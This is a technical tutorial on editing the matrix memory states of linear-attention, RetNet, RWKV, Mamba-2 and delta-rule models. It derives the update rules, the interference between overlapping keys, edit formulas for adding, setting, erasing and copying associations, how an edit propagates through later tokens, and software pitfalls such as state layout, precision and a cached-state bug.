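# Editing the matrix memory of linear-attention, RetNet, RWKV and delta-rule models

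## Models that keep their memory in a matrix

Linear-attention models, RetNet, RWKV and delta-rule models are recurrent neural networks, which means they read text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and carry a memory of fixed size from each token to the next. Older recurrent networks kept their memory in a vector, which is a list of numbers. These newer models keep it in matrices, and each matrix acts as a store of key-value pairs. The key is an address, the value is the content at that address, and a third vector, the query, is used to look up values. Researchers have begun to edit these matrices directly while a model runs, either to find out what they hold or to steer the output. The effect of such an edit can be predicted with a short calculation, and most of the difference between models is in one factor of that calculation.

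### From attention to a matrix

The transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no memory of fixed size. Its attention layers keep the key and the value of every earlier token. For each new token they compare the query with all those keys, turn the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and return the weighted average of the values. Both the store and the work per token grow with the text. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the softmax weight with a plain dot product between transformed keys and queries, and this frees the order of multiplication. Leaving normalisation aside:

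oₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼᵀqₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ

The middle expression needs every past key and value. The one on the right needs only the sum in brackets, a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. This is the matrix state S. Each token adds one term to it, and a read is one multiplication:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is an outer product whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. The rows of S therefore correspond to value channels and the columns to key channels. Katharopoulos and colleagues, the RetNet paper, and the paper on RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 use the transpose, with keys as rows, so their formulas multiply in the opposite order. The formulas below have values as rows, and anyone using them in code should check how the code lays out its state.

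The 2020 version has two more parts. It passes keys and queries through the function elu(x) + 1, which keeps every entry positive. It also keeps a running sum of the transformed keys as a second memory, and divides each reading by a value computed from that sum. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that later work found the division unnecessary. Most current models normalise the output of the read instead.

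*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s. In that design, one network with fixed weights produces the changing weights of another. In this view, S is a small one-layer network that the rest of the model updates at every token.

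A conventional recurrent network has the update sₜ = σ(A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ), where s is a vector, x is the input, A and B are weights that stay fixed after training, and σ is a squashing function. Its state has no separate addresses. The RWKV family switched from a vector to a matrix between RWKV-4 and RWKV-5. For each channel, RWKV-4 keeps a running weighted sum of past values and a running sum of the weights, and divides the first by the second, so each channel holds a single average of its past. RWKV-5, described in *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), gives each head a matrix, as does every later version. A head is one of several copies of the mechanism that run side by side in a layer. In RWKV-7, a head holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, while a vector over the same channels would hold 64.

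Even so, the memory is small compared with the model, and it has to hold everything the model retains of a long text. In *StateX*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 12.6 million state entries in a gated-linear-attention model with 1.37 billion parameters, and 25.0 million in a Mamba-2 model with 1.34 billion.

### Why keys interfere

Suppose all keys have length one, and read the state with a key kⱼ that an earlier token wrote. The result is

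S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢᵀkⱼ) vᵢ

Reading with kⱼ returns the wanted value in full, plus every other value in proportion to the overlap between its key and kⱼ. Yang (2025), in *Toward More Expressive yet Scalable RNNs*, calls the second term the retrieval error. For example, the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, so after both associations are written, reading with k₁ gives v₁ + 0.6 v₂. A query that doesn't equal either key can avoid this error. The query (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to k₂ and returns 0.8 v₁ without any v₂. A trained model can learn such queries, so overlap between keys does not always spoil a reading, but the room for them runs out as the matrix stores more associations.

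The memory's capacity is limited because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so beyond d associations some keys must overlap. Random keys interfere with each other well before that. Two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125 in size, so with sixty unrelated values stored, their combined leakage is about as large as the value being read.

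Schlag and colleagues tested the limit with small models. They trained each model to read a sequence of random key-value pairs, with no key repeated, and then return the value for one of the keys when given that key again. They varied the number of pairs from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at 60 pairs, very close to the geometric limit of 64. When feature maps expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors began at about the same numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of them, though it too had trouble converging fully beyond 500 keys.

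These models had learned their keys, so the onset near 64 is close to the best that a purely additive memory of that width can do when the task demands exact recall. Better update rules and bigger states both improve recall. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to recall 256 pairs from a sequence of 2,048 tokens. A model with a state of 8,192 numbers got 72.93% of the answers right, and one with a state twice that size got 94.97%. Each figure is the best result from three learning rates.

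Because of interference, adding an association v kᵀ to the matrix changes the reading for every query that overlaps with k, including queries unrelated to the purpose of the edit. This unintended change is called collateral change, and when the memory is crowded, there are few directions in which an edit would avoid it.

### Letting the old state shrink

The additive rule never removes anything. Most of its successors multiply the old state by a factor below one at each token, which researchers call decay or a forget gate. All of them fit one pattern:

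Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + (write)

The transition matrix Mₜ determines what happens to everything already in the state, including any edit a researcher has made. It multiplies S on the right because it acts on the key side, the columns of S.

RetNet, introduced in *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), has the simplest version. Each head has one constant γ, so M = γI, where I is the identity matrix. By default the first head has γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵, the second 1 − 2⁻⁶, and so on, with the same set in every layer. These constants are not trained and do not depend on the text. RetNet also rotates its keys and queries by an angle that depends on the token's position. The key that stores an association therefore depends on where it occurred, so an editor who wants to imitate a write at position 50 needs the key as rotated for position 50.

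RWKV-5 replaced the single number with a vector w that has one decay factor per key channel, M = diag(w). The vector is learned during training and then fixed. RWKV-6 instead computes wₜ from the current and previous tokens, so how quickly the state decays depends on the text. Gated linear attention (GLA) has the same state update.

Irie and Gershman's table of update rules, read with their own layout, attaches GLA's decay to the value channels. The RWKV-7 paper, Yang, and Shen and colleagues all attach it to the key channels. The table probably mixes the two layouts, since the other three sources agree. Someone editing the memory who followed the table literally would expect decay to weaken certain parts of a stored value, but it weakens the response to certain parts of the query.

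RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 also handle the current token separately. They compute the output from the old state plus the current outer product, in which a learned bonus u weights each key channel. They then add the outer product to the state without the bonus. A change to the stored write at token t therefore affects that head's readings only from token t + 1 on.

Mamba-2 comes from research on state space models, and its papers use different notation. Shen and colleagues rewrite its update with keys and values, which gives the familiar outer product: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜvₜkₜᵀ. The decay αₜ is one number per head that varies with the token, and the step size Δₜ controls both the decay and the strength of the write. The heads of a Mamba-2 layer share keys and queries but store different values, whereas each GLA head has its own keys and queries.

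### The delta rule as a gradient step

Decay weakens whole channels or the whole state, so it cannot remove a single association. The delta rule is more selective because it reads the memory's current output for a key and corrects that output.

The derivation starts from an error. For a key k and a value v, a good memory has S k close to v, so define

L(S) = ½ ‖S k − v‖²

Change S by a small matrix D. To first order L changes by (S k − v)ᵀD k, which is the sum of the entries of D, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of (S k − v)kᵀ. So the gradient of L is (S k − v)kᵀ. One step of size β against the gradient gives

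Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

and collecting the terms that contain the old state gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The bracket is the transition matrix, and the rest is the write. The model computes βₜ, the write strength, from the current token and keeps it between 0 and 1. Multiplying both sides by kₜ shows what β does:

Sₜkₜ − vₜ = (1 − βₜ‖kₜ‖²)(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)

With a key of length one, a write at β = 0.5 halves the error, and a write at β = 1 removes it, so the memory returns exactly v. Schlag and colleagues, who introduced this rule for linear transformers, scaled their keys so that the entries add up to one. This makes the length less than one unless a single channel carries the whole key, and with a key that short, even β = 1 replaces the old value only partly. RWKV-7 scales the key it uses for removal to length one.

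In the two-key example above, the delta rule stores the new association exactly but weakens the older one by 36%, because their keys overlap. The state holds v₁ under k₁ = (1, 0), and the next token writes v₂ under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with β = 1. Before the write, reading with k₂ returns 0.6 v₁. The rule subtracts this from v₂ and adds (v₂ − 0.6 v₁)k₂ᵀ to the state, so reading with k₂ then returns exactly v₂. Reading with k₁ now returns 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂, whereas under the additive rule it would have returned v₁ + 0.6 v₂.

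The other rules are also gradient steps, but on different losses. Irie and Gershman derive the additive rule from the loss −vᵀS k, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the reading grows in the direction of v. Writing the same pair twice under this rule doubles the reading, whereas repeating a delta write that has already succeeded changes nothing. Adding the penalty ½(1 − λ)‖S‖² to the additive loss makes the memory decay by the factor λ, so RetNet's constant is a kind of weight decay.

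Schlag and colleagues compared the additive and delta rules on sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys. Keys often received a new value, and the model had to return the latest one. It learned to do this with the delta rule but not with the additive rule. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The delta rule lowered it from 38.3 to 35.5 in a model with 40 million parameters and from 33.0 to 31.5 in one with 90 million. When they carried the memory across segments without a reset, perplexity was above 260 with the additive rule and 29.4 with the delta rule.

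Yang points out that each delta-rule write clears only one direction of the key space, so emptying a memory with d key channels takes d writes. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a decay αₜ, one number per head. Yang reports results for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity was 17.72 for DeltaNet, 16.56 for Mamba-2 and 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet, and average scores on recall tasks were 26.2, 29.8 and 30.6 respectively. Most of the gain over DeltaNet seems to have come from the decay, since Mamba-2, which has a decay but no delta rule, performs nearly as well as Gated DeltaNet.

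### The update rules in one notation

The table shows every model in the form Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ plus a write, leaving out feature maps, RetNet's rotation, RWKV's bonus and output normalisation. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Model | Transition matrix Mₜ | Write | What controls forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | vₜkₜᵀ | nothing; the state only accumulates |
| RetNet | γI | vₜkₜᵀ | one constant per head |
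| RWKV-5 | diag(w) | vₜkₜᵀ | one learned constant per key channel |
| RWKV-6 | diag(wₜ) | vₜkₜᵀ | the text, per key channel |
| Gated linear attention | diag(αₜ) | vₜkₜᵀ | the text, per key channel |
| Mamba-2 | αₜI | Δₜvₜkₜᵀ | the text, one number per head |
| DeltaNet | I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ | βₜvₜkₜᵀ | the current key and β |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜvₜkₜᵀ | the current key, β and one decay per head |
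| Kimi Delta Attention | diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜvₜkₜᵀ | the current key, β and a decay per key channel |
| RWKV-7 | diag(wₜ) − κ̂ₜ(aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)ᵀ | vₜk̃ₜᵀ | a removal key, with decay and removal rate per key channel |

In the models from linear attention to Mamba-2, the transition matrix is diagonal, so the key channels don't mix and an old association can only fade. The models from DeltaNet on add a term built from a key, which mixes the channels, so what happens to an old association depends on which keys come later in the text.

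*OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, as Gated DeltaNet with the single decay number replaced by a vector. A single number commutes with any matrix, so Gated DeltaNet gives the same result whether decay comes before or after the removal. The order matters when the decay is a vector, and KDA applies the decay first, then the delta correction to the decayed state.

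RWKV-7 differs most from the plain delta rule. It uses one key for removal (κ̂) and another for the write (k̃), both scaled versions of the same vector. Its removal rate aₜ has an entry for each channel, where DeltaNet uses a single number, β. Its decay does not multiply the removal term, unlike the decay in Gated DeltaNet and KDA. The write has no β because k̃ already includes any reduction the model applies. Copying a DeltaNet-style edit into RWKV-7 therefore requires choosing between the two keys, and the choice affects the result.

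Researchers are still changing the design. Zhou and colleagues keep DeltaNet's lookup key but rescale each channel of the key used to write the correction into the state. Their 340-million-parameter models improved on DeltaNet by 32% in a test of recall from the prompt. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity and general downstream scores stayed level with DeltaNet's.

### Which models use these layers

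RWKV-7, which Peng and colleagues released in sizes from 0.19 to 2.9 billion parameters, is fully recurrent, with no attention layers. The larger recent releases are mostly hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention because attention improves recall. Yang reports that adding sliding-window attention, which looks back over a limited stretch of recent tokens, raised Gated DeltaNet's recall score by 9.5 points, from 30.6 to 40.1. The change from DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet had added 4.4 points.

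Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses KDA. These models all have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models (2025) use Mamba-2 and have a smaller share of attention layers. The 8-billion-parameter version has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers.

The ratio matters for editing because each attention layer keeps its own record of earlier tokens, and changing a matrix state doesn't alter the entries already in that record. If an edit removes a fact from the recurrent layers of a hybrid and the model still produces the fact, the attention layers may have supplied it. Experiments on models without attention avoid this problem, but the available models of this kind are much smaller.

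### Patching and steering

Patching is one of two kinds of experiment that recur in the work on these models. It replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another run, such as one on a prompt that names a different city. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the replaced part carried information that the output depends on.

Steering means changing a model's internal states to push its output towards a chosen behaviour or token. The researcher decides what to add or remove, and steering succeeds if the output changes as intended and the text stays coherent.

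## What it means to edit a matrix memory

To edit a matrix memory, a researcher stops the model between two tokens, changes the matrix S, and lets the model continue from there. The new state is S + D, where D is the change. Because the read is linear, a query q now returns Sq + Dq, so Dq is the whole immediate effect of the edit on that head. The edits below use different choices of D.

### Adding a pair

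The simplest choice is D = d uᵀ, where u is a direction in key space and d is a vector in value space. The reading for a query q then changes by (uᵀq) d, so u works as an address and d as the content added there. If u and q have length one, the reading changes by d when q points along u, by zero when q is orthogonal to u, and by −d when q points in the opposite direction.

Any other D is a sum of such pairs. Random noise is a sum of many pairs whose addresses point in all directions, so it disturbs every reading. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a dictionary of single pairs for the Qwen3.5 models, whose matrices are 128 × 128. Specifying one pair takes 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted change.

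A vector state has no counterpart to u. In a conventional recurrent network, adding d to the state shifts the next step's input to the squashing function by the same amount, whatever the next token is. Gated vector networks such as the LSTM are a little more selective. Irie and Gershman give the LSTM's output as o ⊙ tanh(c), where c is the stored vector and the gate o depends on the current input, so a token can block an edit to c in some channels. But each channel holds only one number, so it can't store different contents for different queries. A matrix can, because each value channel is a whole row of S, and the query determines what is read from it.

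A matrix edit also cannot reproduce the vector edit. No matrix D makes Dq equal the same nonzero d for every query q, because Dq changes sign when q does. Shifting every reading by d requires adding d to the head's output at each token, which changes the activations and leaves the memory alone. The 2020 version of linear attention comes closest to an exception. Its transformed queries have only positive entries, so they all overlap positively with u = (1, …, 1), and adding duᵀ to the memory pushes every reading in the direction of d, though by an amount that depends on the query.

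### Setting one association

Usually an editor wants something more definite than a push, for example that the memory return a chosen value v′ when the model reads with the key k. This requires Dk = v′ − Sk. Call the right-hand side r. Many matrices satisfy the equation, and the smallest of them is easy to find row by row. Row i of D must have the dot product rᵢ with k. The shortest vector with a given dot product lies along k, because a component at right angles to k adds length and leaves the product unchanged. So row i is rᵢkᵀ/‖k‖², and for a key of length one

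D = (v′ − Sk)kᵀ

This D has the smallest possible sum of squared entries. It is also exactly a delta-rule write with β = 1.

If the key has length 2, the formula for unit keys adds 4r to the reading instead of the intended r. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor of Gated DeltaNet, scales its keys and queries to length one (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026, *The Query Knows What to Forget*). If the code does this after the point where the researcher records the key, the researcher has to apply the same scaling to the recorded key.

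"Smallest" refers to the entries of the matrix, which are a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the memory of a small Qwen3.5 model into a form that a larger one could use. One correction brought the converted matrices much closer to those the larger model would have computed itself, reducing the relative squared error from 1.007 to 0.284. But the predictions moved slightly further from the larger model's own. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions agree, rose from 0.648 to 0.691. The test used only 32 documents, which had also been used to choose between candidate corrections, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, an editor should measure the change in the output as well as in S.

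### What the edit does at other keys

Read the edited state with some other key kⱼ and subtract the old reading:

(S + (v′ − Sk)kᵀ)kⱼ − Skⱼ = (kᵀkⱼ)(v′ − Sk)

This collateral change lies along the correction r at every key, and the overlap affects only its size and sign. It also grows with r, so a large revision to a stored value changes other associations more than a slight one does. Two random unit keys in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so an unrelated association shifts by about 9% of the correction. Gupta and colleagues derive the same relation for the updates that a delta-rule model makes itself, and Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* to explain why revising one stored value disturbs others.

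The two overlapping keys from the earlier example, now with values filled in, are enough to check this by hand. Take

k_A = (1, 0), v_A = (1, 0), k_B = (0.6, 0.8), v_B = (0, 1)

and store both pairs additively, S = v_A k_Aᵀ + v_B k_Bᵀ. The rows of S are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Before any edit, A returns (1, 0.6) and B returns (0.6, 1).

We now change A's value to (−1, 0). The correction is r = (−1, 0) − (1, 0.6) = (−2, −0.6), and adding r k_Aᵀ gives a matrix with the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0.8). The reading at A is now exactly (−1, 0). The reading at B moves from (0.6, 1) to (−0.6, 0.64), a change of 0.6 r. Its first component changes because A's new value leaks into B in place of the old one. Its second component falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of B's own value, because the edit cleared everything the memory returned at k_A, including the 0.6 that had leaked in from B.

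An editor who knows both keys can avoid the damage with a larger edit. The vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to k_B and has dot product 1 with k_A, so D = r (1, −0.75)ᵀ sets A to (−1, 0) and leaves B at (0.6, 1). This edit is 1.25 times as large as the first, and it changes the readings of some queries that the smaller edit would not affect. For example, the query (0, 1) is orthogonal to k_A, but its reading now changes by −0.75 r. For a general overlap c, the size grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 3.2 at c = 0.95. To change or protect several associations at once, the editor can use their unit keys as the columns of a matrix K and the wanted corrections as the columns of R, with zeros for the protected associations. The smallest edit is then R(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ. This requires the keys to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more keys than dimensions.

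### Erasing and copying an address

Erasing is the case v′ = 0. The formula becomes S(I − kkᵀ), and reading with k then returns zero. This removes everything stored along k, whichever token wrote it, so it can't target a single fact. In the example, erasing A also removes 36% of B's own value from a reading at B. Erasing several overlapping keys one after another doesn't clear them all. After erasing A and then B, a reading at A returns (0, −0.384), because the removal at B put something back along k_A. To clear both, the editor has to project out the two directions together, with I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ.

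An editor who knows the unwanted value v as well as its key k can make a more selective edit. Hartl and colleagues propose a new model, KronLSTM, whose update rule corrects only the number vᵀSk, which measures how strongly the memory links k to v. If both vectors have length one, the edit S − (vᵀSk)v kᵀ removes v from what is stored at k and leaves the rest. Applied to v_A and k_A in the example, it changes the reading at B from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1), so B loses the leak from A and keeps its own value. An association stored elsewhere keeps its strength if its key is orthogonal to k or its value is orthogonal to v. The practical limitation is that the editor must know v in the coordinates of that particular head.

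Copying an address takes the value v′ from another run of the same model. If that run ended with the state S′, then

S + (S′ − S)kkᵀ

returns S′k when the model reads with k, and is otherwise an ordinary setting edit with the usual collateral change. This is patching at the level of one association: run the model on "Anna lives in Rome" and on "Anna lives in Oslo", and carry over only what differs at the address of the city. The formula assumes that both runs use the same key. If the other run stored its city under k′, the editor should copy from there to k, with S + (S′k′ − Sk)kᵀ.

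### Changing one token's write, or the whole state

A researcher can also intervene when a token is written to memory. In an additive model, subtracting vₜkₜᵀ right after token t deletes the token's contribution, and adding another pair then replaces it. This differs from setting the value at kₜ, because other keys can still contribute to what kₜ returns. In the two-key example, replacing the write v_A k_Aᵀ with one whose value is (−1, 0) makes A return (−1, 0.6) and B return (−0.6, 1). The 0.6 in A's result is the leak from B, and B's result still includes all of v_B.

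In a delta-rule model, each update partly or fully erases what is stored at the address kₜ before writing a new value there. Young deletes a write in Gated DeltaNet by subtracting βₜvₜkₜᵀ, which removes the new value but does not restore the old one. At βₜ = 1 the address is left empty, whereas a model that never read the token would still have the old content there. Setting βₜ to zero cancels both the write and the erasure, so only the decay acts on the old state. Young reports that replacing a write with a pair from the trained dictionary disturbed the output less than deleting it did at 92.4% of the positions tested, but deletion in that comparison leaves the address cleared. The layer in *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) can erase at one address and write at another within the same step, so no single key describes its update.

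All this applies right after the model processes the token. Later tokens multiply the stored write by their transition matrices, so an editor who wants to remove it later has to subtract the transformed version.

The least selective edit replaces all of S with S′, the matrix from another run. It needs no address, and a matrix has no advantage over a vector here, because either way the layer gets the other run's entire memory. In a hybrid model, S is only part of what the model carries. Cai and colleagues list the keys and values of the attention layers, the matrix states, a short history of recent inputs in each recurrent layer, and the position data, and they require all of these to correspond to the same stretch of text.

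The table collects the edits for a unit key k. For additive models, βₜ = 1.

| Edit | New state | Change in the reading for q |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pair | S + d uᵀ | (uᵀq) d |
| Set the value at k to v′ | S + (v′ − Sk)kᵀ | (kᵀq)(v′ − Sk) |
| Erase the address k | S(I − kkᵀ) | −(kᵀq)Sk |
| Copy the address k from another run | S + (S′ − S)kkᵀ | (kᵀq)(S′ − S)k |
| Delete the write of token t | S − βₜvₜkₜᵀ | −βₜ(kₜᵀq)vₜ |
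| Replace the write of token t | S − βₜvₜkₜᵀ + d uᵀ | (uᵀq) d − βₜ(kₜᵀq)vₜ |
| Replace the whole state | S′ | (S′ − S)q |
| For comparison: add to a vector state | s + d | d, whatever the token |

### Finding the key that later queries will match

The formulas assume that k is known, but finding it is the hard part in a trained model. "Anna" and "city" have no fixed keys, because a layer computes its keys from inputs that already reflect the earlier text. Qwen3.5 has a further source of context. Cai and colleagues describe how the queries, keys and values in each recurrent layer all pass through a short convolution, a weighted mix of the latest few inputs. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives its default width as 4, so the key of a word depends directly on the three tokens before it, and "Anna" after "Dear" gets a different key from "Anna" after "said".

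It is also unclear which token's key to use. If the text reads "Anna moved to Oslo" and the prompt later asks where she lives, the head may have stored the city when the model read "Oslo", under a key that reflects "moved to", but the query that retrieves it comes from the end of the question.

What happens if the editor picks a key that is only roughly right? Let the query have the overlap ρ with the edited key, q = ρk + q⊥, where q⊥ is the part at right angles to k. After the edit, the reading is

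ρv′ + Sq⊥

Gupta and colleagues use this decomposition to show that a model's own delta writes leave unchanged whatever the old state returns for q⊥. Suppose the memory holds a value v under its true key, and the editor sets v′ at a key that overlaps with the true one by 0.6. The true key now returns 0.64 v + 0.6 v′, slightly more of the old value than of the new. Someone who saw only the model's output could easily conclude that the model doesn't use its memory.

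Gupta and colleagues also tested whether reading outside the current key matters in practice. They added a second erase direction to Gated DeltaNet-2, computed from the query and orthogonal to the key, and trained models with 340 million parameters. On a test that required finding one hidden item in a text of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 91.6% in the first training run and from 50.6% to 84.2% in the second. A fixed random direction reached only 66.0% in the first run but 82.0% in the second, so the evidence for using the query itself is weaker than these gains suggest.

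A more promising approach is to take the address from the query that reads the memory. The editor runs the model on the question, records the query at the position where the model produces the answer, and scales it to length one. An edit at this address, made just before that reading, is certain to change it. Whether the edit also works for other phrasings depends on how well their queries overlap with the recorded one, which the editor can measure beforehand. If the overlaps are low, the editor can set values along several query directions at once, though this causes more collateral change.

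Even a well-chosen key covers only one head. Cai and colleagues report that each key head serves two matrices with different values in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, and three in the 27-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's default configuration has 32 layers, three-quarters of them recurrent, and 32 value heads in each recurrent layer, which makes 768 matrices. Copies of a fact may be stored in many of them.

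### Software traps

An edit with the right formula can still fail in software, often without an error message, and the matrix layout is easy to get wrong. The GPU program documented in Modular's *gated delta* stores the state with keys as rows, so the pair d uᵀ must be added as u dᵀ. Keys and values in Qwen3.5 are both 128 wide by default, so a transposed edit still fits the array but makes an unrelated change. Young's equations mix the two layouts, with keys as rows in the model's own write and values as rows in the learned pairs. A quick test is to set the value at k to v′ and then multiply the stored matrix by k, which should return v′.

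Low precision can also erase an edit. Modular's program can store the state in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Rounding then removes any addition smaller than roughly 0.2% of the entry it is added to.

Comparisons between conditions go wrong when the code changes the state in place, as both Modular's program and the Qwen3.5 code that Young used do at each update. If a researcher runs the unedited continuation and then the edited one from the same cache, the second run starts from a memory that already contains the first continuation. Saving a reference to the old state doesn't help, because the reference points to the overwritten matrix. With ordinary attention, the researcher could cut the extra entries off the end of the cache, but Cai and colleagues point out that this cannot restore an earlier matrix state. Young made a full copy of the cache for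 every condition. Running the unedited condition both before and after the edited one shows whether the copies are separate.

Intermediate states are also hard to edit. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes the parallel method these models use to process a prompt quickly. It cuts the text into chunks, carries the state only from chunk to chunk, and handles the tokens inside a chunk with large matrix products. The state after, say, the tenth token of a chunk never exists in memory, so it can't be edited. The researcher can process the text one token at a time, which is slow, or split the prompt at the point of the edit. Some edits can be made without the state. Changing vₜ before the parallel computation replaces the content of that token's write, and setting βₜ to zero removes both the write and the clearing.

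When a prompt is split, the short convolution also matters, because it keeps a small cache of recent inputs alongside the matrix. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong cache in Qwen3.5-9B. They set only the convolution caches to zero at 16 points in various texts, then let the model read the same 32 tokens as the undisturbed model. After four tokens they restored either the correct matrices or the correct convolution caches. Four tokens later, the KL divergence from the undisturbed model was 0.070 where they had restored the convolution caches and 0.007 where they had restored the matrices. By then the wrong inputs had dropped out of the convolution, but the keys and values computed from them remained in the matrix state. Someone who copies a whole matrix state from another run but leaves the old convolution cache in place creates a similar mismatch, and may attribute its effects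 to the swap.

The most serious pitfall for work on Qwen3.5 was a bug in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models. According to Transformers' *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, the commit that fixed it, the Gated DeltaNet layers used their cached state only when the model received a single token. When it received several tokens at once, the layers silently started again from zero. Generating one token at a time was safe, but a researcher who split a prompt, edited the cached matrices after the first part and passed in the rest in one call would have got the same output with and without the edit, and might have concluded that the memory had no influence.

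Qwen3-Next had the same bug. In OLMo Hybrid, another model that mixes the two kinds of layer, the matrix state was passed on correctly and only the convolution cache was lost. The commit fixed all three models, and Transformers' *Release v5.7.0* lists the Qwen3.5 fix. Results from earlier versions are suspect if they depend on multi-token calls from an edited cache.

The developers' new test runs a multi-token call and a call with only its first token from the same cache, then compares the two outputs for that token. They should match, but in the old code every element differed. Editors can add a cruder test that doesn't depend on the library by setting all the cached matrices to zero and continuing the run. If the output stays the same, the code is not reading them.

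## How an edit travels through later tokens, compared with a vector-state RNN

The formulas above give the reading right after an edit, but the reading that matters usually comes later, after more tokens have each updated the matrix. For the models covered here, though not for an LSTM, a short rule gives exactly what remains of the edit at that point.

### The rule

Let the model read the same text twice, and in one of the runs add D to the state of one head after token s. From then on both runs update the state by Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + Wₜ, where Wₜ is the write. With S′ for the state in the edited run, subtraction gives

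S′ₜ − Sₜ = (S′ₜ₋₁Mₜ + Wₜ) − (Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + Wₜ) = (S′ₜ₋₁ − Sₜ₋₁)Mₜ

The model's own writes cancel. If δS stands for the difference between the runs,

δSₜ = δSₜ₋₁Mₜ, and therefore δSₜ = D Mₛ₊₁Mₛ₊₂ ⋯ Mₜ

Now take the simplest edit, D = d uᵀ. The transition matrices multiply from the right, so they change uᵀ and leave d alone:

δSₜ = d uₜᵀ, with uₜᵀ = uᵀMₛ₊₁ ⋯ Mₜ

The content of the edit stays fixed while its address changes. A later query qₜ picks up d times the single number uₜᵀqₜ.

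For example, suppose an edit adds d at the address u = (1, 0) in a Gated DeltaNet head, and the next token has the key k = (0.6, 0.8), β = 1 and a decay of 0.9. The new address is 0.9 uᵀ(I − kkᵀ) = (0.576, −0.432). The edit now adds 0.576 d to the read for the query (1, 0), instead of d, and −0.432 d to the read for the query (0, 1), which it did not affect before. Both changes are still multiples of d.

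Each pair in an edit travels with its own address, and edits made at different times add up. Replacing a whole state follows the same rule, with D as the difference between the two states.

One can also carry the query backwards instead of carrying the address forwards. Multiplying any edit D at token s by the vector Mₛ₊₁ ⋯ Mₜqₜ gives the change D would cause in the reading at token t, so the vector only has to be computed once for all possible edits at token s. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, used the one-step version of this vector to compress the memory of hybrid models. They ranked the key channels of each head by the average squared entry of Mₜqₜ, split the ranking into eight groups, and stored one group at a time in 4 bits. Storing a higher-ranked group this way generally raised perplexity more, both in Qwen3.8-27B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and in Kimi Linear.

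In the delta rule, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(v − Sₜ₋₁k)kᵀ, only βvkᵀ cancels between the runs. The rest of the second term contains the old state, which differs between the runs, so it belongs to Mₜ. It is easy to cancel the whole term by mistake, and Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters. They recorded the keys, values, queries and gates of 32 heads of Qwen3.8-27B on four texts and replayed 8,192 updates. At update 256 they introduced one rounding error, of the kind that low-precision storage causes, and tracked its effect over the remaining 7,936. In a second replay they computed every correction from the undisturbed state, so that the corrections cancelled and the error could only decay. The summed squared output error was 27 times as large in the second replay as in the first for 6-bit rounding, and 19 times as large for 8-bit rounding. This corresponds to a factor of four to five in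 the size of the output error. These figures are for rounding noise, and the effect on a targeted edit may differ, depending on its address.

### What the rule assumes

The cancellation works only if Mₜ and Wₜ are the same in both runs. They are if the text after the edit is unchanged and the researcher has edited a single layer. A layer computes its keys, values and gates from its input, which comes from the layers below, and a change in its matrix cannot affect those layers. In Qwen3.5, the short convolution also works on these inputs, and Cai and colleagues describe separate projections of the input for the decay, the write strength and an output gate. None of these calculations uses the matrix.

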